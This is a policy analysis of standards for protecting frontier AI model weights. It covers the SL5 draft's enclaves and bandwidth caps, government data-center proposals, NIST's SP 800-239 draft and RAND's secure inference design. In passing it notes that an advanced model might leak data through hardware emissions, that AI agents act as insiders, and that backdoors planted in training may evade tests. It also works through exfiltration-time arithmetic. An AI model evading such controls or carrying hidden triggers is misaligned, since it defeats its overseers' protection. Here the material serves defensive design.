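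The SL5 Network contains weight enclaves, which are smaller networks for the machines that directly handle the weights of protected models. Developers train, fine-tune and run the models there, and study their internal workings. Everyone else on the SL5 Network can send requests to a model in an enclave and receive its answers, but cannot read its weights. Each enclave has a narrow, controlled connection to the rest of the SL5 Network, which is itself cut off from the outside world. The drafters call the enclaves "air-gapped", although the term normally means having no network connection at all.

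Enclaves and the rest of the SL5 Network have different rules for software. An enclave runs only programs on an approved list, each of which staff have tested and cryptographically signed. Its rules ban interactive coding, so a researcher can't edit and rerun code directly on the training machines. She has to test the change elsewhere and wait for the signed version to reach the enclave. The rest of the network allows quick experiments with code that hasn't had full human review, if it runs in a confined environment with few privileges. One of the main intended uses is automated research, in which a protected model writes and runs experiments itself. The model's weights stay in the enclave, but its untested code runs outside.

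Data from outside first enters a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools screen it for poisoned training data, prompts meant to subvert a model, and malicious code, and human reviewers check all or a sample of what the tools quarantine. This is the defense against sabotage, but the drafters acknowledge that detecting such material reliably is an open research problem and that the best available measures are insufficient against sophisticated adversaries. They still expect developers to build the staging area because better detectors could be used there if researchers invent them.

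The public cannot reach anything in the SL5 Network, so a developer could not run a public chatbot or sell access to a model over the internet from inside it. Thiergart had already asked in 2025 whether developers could keep serving a model at all under SL5. A company that offers a model in either of these ways has to keep another copy of its weights under weaker protection. The draft therefore suits models that a developer has not released or uses only internally. Thiergart's profile at MATS, a research training program, describes the goal as SL5 for developers' "core internal operations". RAND's separate design for secure inference centers covers running finished models for outside users.

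### The bandwidth limit

A thief who has defeated every other defense still has to get the weights out of the enclave. In the SL5 Task Force's *Prevent Exfiltration*, the control on unauthorized removal of data, the drafters require a physical device that caps how much data can leave each second. The cap holds even if the thief controls the software inside and no alarm goes off. The time that a theft takes is then simple to calculate:

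time = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ bits per second

The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, at one byte (eight bits) each, come to 8 trillion bits. The table shows how long the weights would take to leave under three possible limits, and how much ordinary text each limit would let through at four bytes per token.

| Outbound limit | Time to remove the weights | Text that can leave |
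|---|---|---|
| 0.25 megabits per second | About a year | About 8,000 tokens per second |
| 1 megabit per second | About 93 days | About 31,000 tokens per second |
| 1 gigabit per second | About 2.2 hours | About 31 million tokens per second |

The method works because a model is much larger than its answers. At 1 megabit per second, about 600 researchers could each receive 50 tokens per second, which is faster than anyone reads, while a thief using the entire connection would need three months to copy the weights. The draft standard says that the method depends on this difference in size and that a developer needs other controls if it does not hold. It also suggests ways to save bandwidth, such as discarding a model's intermediate reasoning before sending its answer, or combining results inside the enclave and sending out only the totals.

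The draft sets no threshold and lists the right figure as an open question. Each developer would choose its own limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The choice depends on how soon the developer would notice a theft and how long the weights would remain valuable. A delay of 93 days is not much of an obstacle in itself to the attacker in the threat model, who is prepared to work for years. The delay helps if the company's monitoring is likely to find an intruder within a few weeks, or if a thief who wants to stay hidden can use only a small part of the connection. At a tenth of the capacity, the same theft would take about two and a half years.

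A thief could also shorten the time by storing each parameter in four bits instead of eight, which would cut 93 days to 46 but probably reduce the model's quality. If a developer kept the same model in four enclaves, each with its own 1-megabit limit, a thief inside all of them could take a quarter of the weights from each and finish in 23 days. Developers should therefore set a combined limit for all the enclaves that hold the same model, although the draft does not require one.

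The cap does not protect small secrets. A valuable training technique may take only a few lines of code, as Thiergart pointed out, and would pass through in an instant. The cap also does not prevent distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers, because the connection exists to carry those answers.

The limit causes the most trouble for training spread over several sites. In the usual method, each site holds a copy of the model and uses its own share of the data to calculate a correction for every parameter. All the sites then combine their corrections before they continue. At one byte per correction, a full set is as large as the model, so sending it once at 1 megabit per second would take 93 days. Training normally requires many thousands of these exchanges.

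Each enclave must be in a single facility, and no network may connect it directly to another enclave, so developers cannot avoid the connection cap by linking sites. Anything too large for the capped connection has to travel on encrypted physical media under guard. A portable drive can hold 8 trillion bits, or one terabyte, but a courier can make only a few trips a day. Training methods that let each site work alone for long stretches might still be workable. With ordinary methods, a developer would have to fit the whole training run into one facility and find a site with enough power for it.

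The SL5 Task Force is not sure that this rule is necessary. Its *Open Questions* asks whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in series. The Task Force accepts that, if no one can, relying on physical media could rule out training across sites, and it invites evidence about the links and ideas for training without them. A developer planning its next data centers would want an answer before choosing between one very large site and several smaller ones. The question was still open after the June update.

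### Chips, racks and suppliers

AI chips (accelerators) hold the weights unencrypted while they calculate. In an ordinary server, they take instructions from a host computer, and someone who gains full control of the host may be able to read their memory. Under the draft, each accelerator controls access to its own memory, and the host cannot override it even with administrator privileges. When encrypted data arrives, the accelerator blocks the host's access before decrypting the data and restores it only after encrypting the results. It also encrypts everything it sends to neighboring accelerators.

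For this to work, the accelerator itself has to be trustworthy. The manufacturer would build a secret key into each accelerator, which would use it to prove its identity and show that it started up with approved firmware, its most basic software. Other machines could check this proof before sending it weights. The accelerator would reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature and run only signed code, down to the small programs that carry out individual mathematical operations.

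Even with signatures, an attacker who controls the host could run approved operations in an order that leaks data, though each one is harmless alone. The draft suggests that the accelerator could accept only approved sequences, or that developers could merge operations into larger blocks and check those instead. Another open question in the draft is whether either method is practical for real training, because researchers change their training programs often.

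These features must all be in the design before the chipmaker sends it to the factory. The draft therefore tells developers to put them into purchase contracts and to approach chipmakers during chip design. The drafters also require protection against physical tampering at every stage from design and manufacture to operation, and want buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. They are unsure whether suitable accelerators will be available in time for 2028 or 2029. *AI Security Priorities* likewise treats hardware that would enforce the protection of weights as still to be developed.

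If the accelerators were delayed, a developer could still build the Red Zones and cap the bandwidth, because neither depends on a new chip. But it would lack its main defense against an intruder who controls the servers inside the enclave, and the outer defenses would have to make up for that.

The draft requires shielding for the racks as well as the building. Rack enclosures must weaken electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz, so that only about one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets through. One reason is that states can reconstruct information from stray emissions. The drafters also think that an advanced model might learn to send messages out by varying its hardware's emissions, so the shielding has to block such messages too. They have not settled whether every rack needs to meet the full specification.

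The rules for suppliers are less developed than the rules for chips. Ten of the 43 controls, on matters such as counterfeit parts, subcontractors and inspections, mainly refer developers to NIST's guide on supply-chain risk, SP 800-161, and add little that is specific to AI. That guide may well be sound, but it was not written to counter an attacker with $1 billion to spend. The rules also call for a diverse range of suppliers, except in markets where diversity is not possible. Frontier developers depend on very few makers of advanced accelerators, so the exception would often apply to the most important component.

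Much of what is new in the draft also has an uncertain legal status, because explanatory text in an overlay does not bind a company. The bandwidth cap and the ban on interactive coding both appear in "supplemental guidance". The guidance is worded as mandatory, but the exfiltration control itself only requires the company to prevent exfiltration and to test for it, at a frequency the company chooses. If the task force wants an assessor to be able to fail a developer that has no cap, it should move the cap into the control itself.

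### Five levels of staff access

The draft assigns every job at a developer to one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for the custodians of the weights. Federal regulations similarly grade national security positions at three levels, according to the damage their holders could do (eCFR, *Sensitivity level designations and investigative requirements*). The draft has two more levels because it covers the whole company, including staff who never work with a protected model.

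The obligations increase with each level. Staff at the lowest level sign a nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge that the company monitors its systems. At SenL-3 they must also report foreign contacts and accept restrictions on second jobs. SenL-4 adds notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves the company. The company would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. That difference is small, so most of the added protection comes from interviews and closer monitoring. The drafters doubt that private vetting is good enough for this attacker, which is partly why they add other safeguards. At least one SenL-5 custodian must take part in every action that touches the weights and requires two people's approval, and two authorized people must be present in a Red Zone at all times.

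The access rules may not work together as the drafters intend. Only SenL-5 holders may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and SenL-5 is meant for weight custodians. But anyone who uses the SL5 Network must work in a Red Zone, including researchers who only run experiments outside the enclaves. Either the company gives hundreds of researchers its highest clearance, so that the level does little to distinguish custodians from other staff, or custodians spend much of their time escorting colleagues. Offices and enclaves probably need separate entry rules, with SenL-5 reserved for the enclaves.

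Thiergart argued in 2025 that developers could not simply copy government practice because clearances take too long, many of the technical staff are not US citizens, and strict compartments would slow research too much. The draft addresses the first two problems by creating levels that a company can administer itself, and the third by applying the strictest rules mainly to the enclaves. It leaves open how to screen foreign staff to an equivalent standard and how to monitor employees in states with strong privacy laws.

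### Nevo's national sprint

Several of these gaps cannot be filled by a company alone. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo proposed that the government fill them. Nevo worked on the RAND study that defined SL5, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, published the proposal in a collection on AI for science and security.

Nevo gives two reasons why companies will spend too little on security on their own. First, a developer suffers only part of the harm from a breach. For example, if a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in wartime, the developer's peacetime profits are unaffected. Second, a company that spends heavily on security falls behind rivals that don't. As evidence, Nevo cites the companies' safety plans at the time. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI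 had committed to no concrete security measures for models with comparable dangers. Companies may do more than their published plans require, but these plans required far less than SL5.

The National Security Council and the White House science office would coordinate the sprint over two to three years. Nevo divides the technical work among agencies with relevant expertise, including the National Security Agency (NSA), the defense research agency DARPA, the cybersecurity agency CISA, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

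| Area | What the government would do | Main agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Share anti-tamper and emission-control technology; fund research on secure chips and clusters; trace the supply chain from factory to data center | DARPA, National Science Foundation, Commerce Department |
| Software | Give developers better tools for auditing their code; find ways to replace insecure components and to prove mathematically that software behaves as intended | NSA, CISA, DARPA |
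| Personnel | Develop screening for staff with sensitive access; help companies control access to weights; set up channels for reporting threats | CISA, Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, CAISI |
| Facilities | Study feasibility, run small pilots, then build full-scale SL5 data centers with industry | Defense and Energy Departments, CAISI |

Two further programs would support all four areas. In the first, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' credentials, and companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. In the second, intelligence agencies would collect and share information on foreign plans to steal or sabotage AI systems.

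The government can contribute most where it has something companies cannot buy. According to Nevo, it has withheld some anti-tamper technology because of its sensitivity, so a chipmaker trying to meet the SL5 draft may be reinventing existing methods. Only intelligence agencies can lawfully test a company using an intelligence agency's techniques. The case for publicly funding software audits is weaker because developers can hire good auditors and have their own reasons to do so, although better auditing tools would benefit all developers.

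Nevo shares the task force's preference for keeping options open, and argues that developing the tools does not in itself slow AI progress. That is true of research and feasibility studies but less clearly true of the later stages, because the full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars and use chips, power and specialist builders that developers also want. Nevo would limit this risk by starting with pilots that run models but do not train them, so the government could stop before the largest expense if the designs failed.

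The proposal depends on the same hardware as the draft. Nevo wants publicly funded research to bring new security technology to at least Technology Readiness Level 5, roughly the point at which it works in a realistic test. Chipmakers would then have to design it into a commercial product, manufacture it and deliver it in quantity. In 2026, IAPS was still recommending government research on tamper-resistant hardware and a small secure pilot. According to MATS, the SL5 group is now prototyping mock data centers with frontier developers, which should help settle questions about layout and working practices. But a sprint that began today and took the full three years would finish in late 2029, before the chips had been made.

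## The case for dedicated high-security AI data centers

The SL5 draft would have frontier developers rebuild much of their companies. Under a narrower proposal, the government would instead accredit a few dedicated data centers where military and intelligence agencies run AI models on classified information, and hold only those sites to the strictest rules.

A dedicated high-security data center avoids most of the difficulties of accrediting a private company's weights. The information in such a center belongs to the government, so existing rules apply. An official can rate the harm from a leak because the harm would fall on the agency's own mission. Intelligence agencies also have a procedure under ICD 705 for approving the building. No developer has to volunteer, since an agency can write its requirements into the contract for the site and decline to use the site until it meets them.

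Strict rules also disrupt work less in such a place, because analysts running a finished model can use the same software for months. In the MIT report *Securing Intelligence*, Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for AI systems with no outside connection rather than models accessed through a commercial cloud, citing concerns about security, privacy and control of data.

Defense.info, a defense commentary site, also argues for keeping military work out of commercial buildings. Once a data center contributes meaningfully to military activity, commercial work in the same building becomes a liability because an enemy may treat the whole site as a target. Separate sites reduce this risk for commercial customers, but they also make it easier for an enemy to choose which sites to attack.

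### The Action Plan's recommendations

The Trump administration took up the idea in its national AI strategy of July 2025, the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Officials reasoned that AI is already well suited to processing raw intelligence, so agencies will probably use it with some of their most sensitive data. They wanted the data centers where agencies deploy these models to be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors", which is close to RAND's definition of SL5. They made two recommendations:

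- "Create new technical standards for high-security AI data centers." The Defense Department, the intelligence community, the National Security Council and NIST, including its AI center CAISI, would lead the work. They would collaborate with industry and, where appropriate, with federally funded research centers.
- "Advance agency adoption of classified compute environments to support scalable and secure AI workloads."

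Neither recommendation has a deadline or a budget, and it is unclear who is in charge. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, reported that the Defense Department should lead the work on standards, but the plan's wording gives the lead to all four bodies. Each has a claim to it, since the Defense Department grades cloud services, the intelligence agencies accredit secure rooms, NIST maintains the catalogue of security controls, and the National Security Council coordinates the others. A joint standard could spare builders from having to meet several sets of rules, but sharing the lead also lets each body wait for the others to act. Almost a year later, the American Security Project was still calling for a mechanism to coordinate agencies across sectors in *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026).

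In a different part of the plan, the administration told the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to work with leading AI developers to help them protect their innovations from hackers and insiders. It proposed requirements for government sites but no security standard or accreditation for the developers.

Joe O'Brien of IAPS welcomed the plan for secure sites but thought it needed additional measures. He called for DARPA to fund research on AI hardware and supply chains, since existing methods might not stop the attackers the plan describes. He also said that private firms, many of them new to defense work, will inevitably help build the centers, and he wanted the Defense Department to vet and monitor everyone involved.

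### Progress since July 2025

Agencies and their suppliers have moved faster on classified computing than on the new standards. A year after the Action Plan, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) wrote in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, NIST's draft SP 800-239, that AI data center security still lacked established standards, guidelines and best practices. No standard from the Defense Department, the intelligence community or the National Security Council is publicly known, although any of them could be writing one in secret.

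The most visible activity has been on the civilian side, where a NIST workshop on July 22 and 23, 2026, brought the people writing the competing standards together with the agencies that would have to adopt one. NIST's (2026) agenda listed opening remarks from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and named staff of the Defense Department's supercomputing program as chairs of discussions on facilities and standards. Tomlinson, who works at CAISI, spoke on a framework for an AI data center security standard. RAND presented its SL3 work, and Thiergart presented the SL5 draft. Luis Cosio, also of the SL5 group, presented "AI705", an overlay that adapts the ICD 705 rules to work areas at frontier data centers.

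The Defense Department has concentrated on computing capacity. According to Defense.info, the department's January 2026 AI strategy commits substantial resources to expanding it, and the latest defense authorization act requires the department to form a committee to assess foreign AI developments and risks to infrastructure. Section 1513 of the act also requires a security framework for the AI that the department buys.

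Companies are selling classified computing under the existing rules. In June 2026 Amazon launched a "Secret Cloud" for industry's classified work and offered intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits, as Konkel (2026) reported in *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*. A month later CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and the defense contractor Leidos announced plans to run CoreWeave's cloud for defense and intelligence customers. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, reported that the equipment will sit in SCIF-accredited data centers.

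The Pentagon also wants to train AI models on classified material, in addition to running finished ones. *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, an article in The Decoder, describes a plan to train copies of companies' models in accredited data centers. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would get access only in rare cases and with a clearance. The department intends to start with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images, to see how well the models perform.

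The Army's projects are further from the Action Plan's purpose. *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026) reports that a call for industry's ideas drew 200 proposals. In November the Army offered developers long leases at nine of its sites, including Fort Bragg and Fort Hood. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the Army will not consider a data center without a power plant attached. These would be commercial data centers on Army land. A base's fence and guards would keep out some intruders, but they would not make the computers fit for classified work.

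If the government builds data centers before the new standards exist, and those standards require different chips, cabling or shielding, it will have to refit its newest sites or exempt them. SCIF accreditation covers the physical space. It does not test whether an AI accelerator shields its memory from the host computer, or how quickly weights could leave over the network. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, IAPS treats planning and construction, along with operation, as central to data center security.

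### NIST's draft on AI data centers

Guo and Tomlinson based SP 800-239 on NIST's earlier work on supercomputers, which includes a model of how the parts of a supercomputing center fit together and an overlay of security controls for such centers. They compared that model with an AI data center and used the differences to identify threats and remedies. SP 800-239 divides the data center's computing environment into four zones.

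| Zone | What happens there | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Dense racks of accelerators train and run models | Customers who share hardware; data left in accelerator memory; tampered firmware |
| Data storage | Storage systems hold training data, databases and models | Theft of data or weights; poisoned training data |
| Access | Users and administrators log in; a gateway routes requests to models; other machines move data in and out | Malicious prompts; attempts to copy a model through its answers; floods of costly requests |
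| Management | Staff configure the machines, watch for anomalies and keep logs | Remote-control hardware that bypasses the operating system |

The access zone does much more in an AI data center than in a supercomputing center, which typically serves scientists with accounts. An AI data center may take requests from the public and fetch outside documents while it composes an answer. Each of these connections gives an attacker another way in, so Guo and Tomlinson want operators to log requests and responses and monitor the gateway closely.

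The management zone has fewer users but more powerful tools. Each server has a small separate processor, the baseboard management controller, which lets administrators restart the machine, update its firmware and change how it boots. An intruder who takes over this processor works beneath the operating system, so wiping the server and reinstalling its software may not remove them. The authors rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data center.

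The authors list 14 groups of threats and challenges. Some concern reliability as much as security, such as faulty chips that silently produce wrong results. Others directly concern model weights. Insiders can copy a model, and the authors count AI agents as insiders because they act on their own within the system. Training across several data centers exposes the links between them to interception. Companies that rent out computing face what the authors call a three-way trust dilemma. The model's owner wants to keep the weights from the operator and other customers. The customers want to keep their data private from the owner and the operator, and the operator has to guard against malicious code from the owner or the customers.

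Guo and Tomlinson offer six sets of recommendations:

- Strengthen the access zone, with checks on prompts before they reach the model.
- Monitor and log activity throughout the data center, including access to data and models.
- Verify every user, device and program continuously, and use hardware that proves its software is genuine and keeps data encrypted during computation.
- Require a person's final approval for critical actions.
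- Design training and other jobs to continue when equipment fails.
- Build in security and testing from the start, with continuous results in place of occasional audits.

These are sensible measures, but an assessor could not use them to pass or fail a data center. NIST's page for the draft lists no control families from NIST's catalogue, and the draft does not grade the measures by the attacker each should stop. Its example of human approval concerns putting the wrong model into service, while a standard for weights would need to cover exporting a model. It mentions that some high-security centers can limit the rate of traffic in and out, as the SL5 draft requires, but suggests no rate. It describes sorting raw data, intermediate data and weights by the protection each needs as very important, but leaves that work for later. These gaps fit the draft's stated aim of laying the groundwork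 for future guidelines.

The draft also covers only the computing environment. It leaves the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chain and personnel to a related project. As a result, it lists sophisticated suppliers and insiders as threats but doesn't fully address how to deal with them.

These omissions matter a great deal for a site that has to withstand attack by a state. *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (Brookings, 2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East on March 1, 2026. Encryption would still protect the data on a damaged server, but the agency could no longer use the server. An attacker can also shut down a center by disabling its cooling, without touching its computers. The supply chain needs attention even earlier, because a builder cannot easily replace a suspect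 component once it is in every rack. IAPS wants the Commerce Department to map where the parts come from and discourage builders from buying them in China. NIST's July workshop had sessions on buildings, power controls, staff and suppliers, so work on these gaps has begun.

The administration's Action Plan asked for standards for military and intelligence data centers. The draft is the first public result, but it does not bind those sites. By statute, NIST's standards and guidelines apply to national security systems only if the officials responsible for those systems expressly approve. The Committee on National Security Systems could adopt a finished version, much as it built its own baselines on NIST's catalogue. It would probably need to rewrite parts first, because Guo and Tomlinson describe a large shared facility with outside users and constant traffic, while an intelligence agency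 would want as few outside users and as little traffic as possible.

The draft is voluntary for private companies. The law firm Wiley Rein (2026), in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, notes that Guo and Tomlinson divide responsibility among operators, customers and model owners but assign more of the measures to operators. If a developer rents its computing, a later contract requirement could therefore fall mostly on the operator it rents from.

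NIST accepted comments on the draft until September 25, 2026. The draft's document history on August 24 listed only the July version, so it does not show whether NIST revised the draft after the deadline.

### RAND's secure inference data center

A team at RAND has gone further than NIST by designing SL5 sites that only run trained models, a task known as inference. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* covers the algorithms and the data users send in as well as the weights.

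Designing a data center to withstand a state attacker requires tradeoffs that a list of controls can hide. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) recommends that engineers decide which losses the site must prevent, then set limits on its design, and only then choose defenses against particular threats. It treats connectivity, availability, the movement of materials and the presence of people as tradeoffs between the mission and its protection. RAND favors protection in most of these tradeoffs, using three main techniques.

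Engineers partition the system into separate parts and allow only a few controlled exchanges between them. The part that receives a user's question doesn't need read access to the weights, which can sit in another part that has no direct connection to the user. An attacker who breaks into the first part can send questions from there but must still get through a boundary to reach the weights.

A **data diode** is a link whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. In a common design, a fiber-optic cable has a light source at one end and only a detector at the other. No password or software flaw can make the detector transmit. A firewall can also block traffic in one direction, but an attacker who takes over the firewall can change its rules.

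An inference center needs traffic in both directions, so it would use one diode for questions and another for answers. The weights could also enter through an inbound diode, and nobody could pull them back out along the same path. But the sender receives no acknowledgment that a message arrived, so it has to add redundant data or send the message more than once.

A diode fixes the direction of traffic but does not check its content or limit its volume. Someone who controlled the machines behind the outbound diode could still hide pieces of the weights in the answers. Designers need a second defense on that path, such as the SL5 draft's cap on bandwidth or a device that accepts only answers in a fixed format.

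Devices at the boundaries have to work correctly even when an expert attacks them. Ordinary testing covers only a sample of the possible inputs. A component that accepts a 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing a billion of them every second would take about 585 years. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that the component follows its specification for every input.

Such proofs become much harder as a component grows more complicated. RAND's team therefore keeps the critical parts small and includes only the features each one needs, from the overall concept down to the circuits. It also formally verifies the protocols that govern exchanges between realms. A proof still depends on its specification. If the specification requires a gate to pass every correctly formatted answer, a provably correct gate will pass an answer with stolen data hidden in its wording. A proof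 about the design also doesn't show that the factory built the chip as drawn.

The RAND team concedes that the operating limits make the design unsuitable for general use. Limited connectivity would affect AI agents most. A secure center can receive a steady feed of reports through its inbound diode, but to fetch a particular web page, a model would have to send a request out through the guarded path. Fixed software gives an attacker fewer chances to insert new code but slows the repair of flaws. Restricted access complicates maintenance. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, so a center that admits technicians only occasionally would need spare machines and a way to keep running with broken ones.

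RAND's team says that operators can build such centers today with proven technologies. This seems to conflict with RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was out of reach, and with the SL5 draft's dependence on accelerators that manufacturers do not yet supply. The narrower task explains some of the difference. A center that runs a fixed model has no researchers changing its code and no need to exchange huge updates with other sites. If the weights and the host computers sit together in an isolated realm, the defense can also rely less on each accelerator and more on the boundary around all of them. But operators would still have to turn the available parts into a working center, and the team itself recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes. The claim to SL5 is a well-reasoned prediction that still has to be tested by attacking a prototype with the skill of an intelligence agency.

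### The copy at the developer's site

The main objection to dedicated centers is that the developer still has copies of the weights, and a thief needs only one. The developer trained the model on its own machines and normally keeps copies there to serve customers and build the next version. Thiergart told an audience in 2025 that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centers.

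A simple calculation shows the scale of the problem. Suppose that a model exists at two sites, with independent chances *p* and *q* of losing it to a thief in a given year:

chance of theft = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of being stolen from the government's site and a 30 percent chance of being stolen from the developer's. The chance that it is stolen from at least one of them is 30.7 percent. Making the government's site ten times safer reduces that only to about 30.1 percent, while halving the chance at the developer's site reduces it to about 15.9 percent. Money spent securing the government's copy does almost nothing to keep the model out of a rival's hands until the developer's copies are nearly as safe.

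Training sites may also be a better target than inference centers, which hold less of what a rival needs to build the next model. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes training sites as a distinct class of infrastructure because they combine weights, proprietary algorithms and training data. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* found that protecting that knowledge from the most capable states might require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on travel and remote work. A secure building for finished models does not provide these protections at the developer's offices.

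Supporters can reply that the Action Plan aims to protect an intelligence agency's use of a model rather than the secrecy of its weights. The agency cares about its sources, the questions its analysts ask and the answers they receive. A spy who steals the weights from the developer learns none of these. The agency also needs a model that works in a crisis and that nobody has altered since it arrived. A dedicated center serves those purposes even if a copy of the same model is for sale abroad.

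The reply becomes stronger if the Pentagon goes ahead with training on classified data. The resulting weights would differ from the developer's and might reveal some of the secrets the model had learned. If those weights never leave the accredited center, there would be no copy elsewhere with weaker protection, so a thief would have to defeat the center's security to get them. The developer's original weights would remain as exposed as before.

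A more ambitious option is for a developer to move an especially dangerous model into a secure inference center after training and delete every other copy. The weights would still be vulnerable during training, which can last weeks or months for large runs. An assessor can confirm that a given machine no longer holds a file, but cannot prove that nobody made another copy. The developer would also have to stop offering the model through its ordinary service, so this could work only for models it never meant to release widely.

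Dedicated centers could help developers indirectly. The government would pay for the first secure racks, diodes and verified components, which their makers could then sell to others. Staff would learn which security rules people can work under. The benefit has limits, because a design that depends on fixed software does not transfer easily to a research cluster. The SL5 draft addresses research clusters directly, and a government program for inference sites would leave much of the work it describes undone.

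None of these replies deals with sabotage during training. If an intruder plants a hidden behavior in the model at the developer's site, the government will bring it into the secure center with the weights. A digital signature can show that the file is the one the developer sent, but not that the developer's training data and code were clean. Tests of the finished model may also miss a behavior that appears only in response to a secret trigger. An official accrediting the center would therefore have good reason to ask how the developer protected the model before delivery, which brings the company's own security back into the assessment.

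## The case against extending accreditation to AI developers

Critics doubt that accreditation would tell officials much about how well a developer protects its models. They argue that documented controls do not show whether a company could stop a real attacker, and that the process is too slow for computing clusters that change every month. They also say that its cost slows research and favors the largest firms, and that a federal seal encourages buyers to stop asking questions about security.

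The best-documented versions of these arguments come from former officials, cloud companies and security engineers who have dealt with accreditation, mostly through FedRAMP, but were not discussing model weights. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, comes closer by applying lessons from FedRAMP's failures to agencies' use of AI, though her concern is the government's data, not developers' weights. These critics' experience is still relevant because several proposals for weights would reuse FedRAMP's controls and methods.

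### Controls on paper and real attackers

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the email accounts of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and industry experts. The nonprofit newsroom ProPublica reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP had authorized the Microsoft government cloud that the hackers entered.

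A cloud service identifies its users by digital tokens signed with a secret key. The hackers had one of Microsoft's signing keys and used it to make their own tokens. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in 2021, but it stopped replacing keys by hand after a large outage and had no automatic system for doing so. The key was for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it work for business and government accounts as well. Microsoft also had no check to detect tokens it had not issued.

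The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert it had written itself, which relied on logs that Microsoft supplied only with a premium license. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, but by the end of the Board's review it still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft could at least revoke the stolen key, which a developer cannot do with stolen weights.

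The Board found that federal compliance rules did not consistently require sound management of such keys. It also found that other large cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, relied as far as possible on tokens it recorded in a database when issuing them, so it could recognize a forgery. Amazon and Google go through FedRAMP too, so customers could not tell from a FedRAMP authorization which providers had this weakness.

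Supporters of accreditation conclude instead that the rules needed better controls, and the Board agreed. It asked NIST to update the control catalogue to cover risks to cloud identity systems, and it asked FedRAMP to re-examine older authorizations, strengthen its logging rules and hold special reviews in high-impact cases. These changes would help against known weaknesses, but the rules can take a long time to require known defenses. Google and others rebuilt their identity systems after a wave of attacks in 2009, and 14 years later the federal rules still did not consistently require comparable protection. AI developers have less experience of attacks, so a list of controls for model weights will probably have unnoticed gaps.

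A company can also satisfy a rule without achieving its purpose. ProPublica reported in July 2025 that, for nearly a decade, Microsoft engineers in China had helped maintain Defense Department cloud systems that held IL4 and IL5 data. The department barred foreigners from such access, so Microsoft used "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who entered the engineers' commands for them. One contractor, which had about 50 escorts, advertised the job from $18 an hour and required a clearance but only preferred technical skills. A former Microsoft engineer who had worked on the system said escorts would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious.

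NIST's guidelines for on-site maintenance already called for escorts to be technically qualified. But the officials who reviewed Microsoft's arrangements relied on the company's written account. ProPublica found that Microsoft's 125-page security plan of February 2025 described escorted access for "non-screened personnel" without mentioning that some of them were foreigners working abroad. The Defense Information Systems Agency accepted the plan. Kratos, which Microsoft paid to assess it, said that its work determines whether controls are "documented accurately". John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the Defense Department, called the episode a case of "not asking the perfect question to the vendor".

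Microsoft said it had disclosed the arrangement, monitored the sessions closely and given its foreign workers no direct access to customer data. ProPublica reported no known attack through this route but noted that one would be hard to detect. Microsoft later confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in its civilian government cloud, according to ProPublica.

The Defense Department responded in September 2025 by banning China-based personnel from working on its cloud systems and requiring companies to keep a record of maintenance by foreign engineers, ProPublica reported. Supporters can fairly say that the rules improved within months of the disclosure. But the disclosure came from journalists, and by ProPublica's account, Pentagon officials under three presidents had not noticed the arrangement.

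The proposals for protecting weights depend on similar human checks. The SL5 draft relies on escorts in its secure zones, and dual authorization relies on a second person who understands what she is approving. Choosing approvers from another team makes it more likely that they cannot understand the training script they are approving. An assessor who found two approvals in the log would pass the control whether or not the second approver understood the script.

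### The speed of the process

Cloud companies have long called FedRAMP slow, costly and inconsistent, according to FedScoop's *Agency FedRAMP usage increased but challenges persist, watchdog finds*. Delays arise when officials write the rules, when they first review a company and when the company later wants to change its system.

CMMC shows how long security rules can take to come into force. In the defense authorization act of December 2019, Congress told the Defense Department to develop a cybersecurity framework for its contractors. The department published a first version of CMMC in January 2020, replaced it with a simpler design in 2021 and then had to complete two rulemakings. It began putting the requirements into contracts on November 10, 2025, and planned to phase them in over three years. If a rule for AI developers took as long, they would release several generations of models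 before it took effect.

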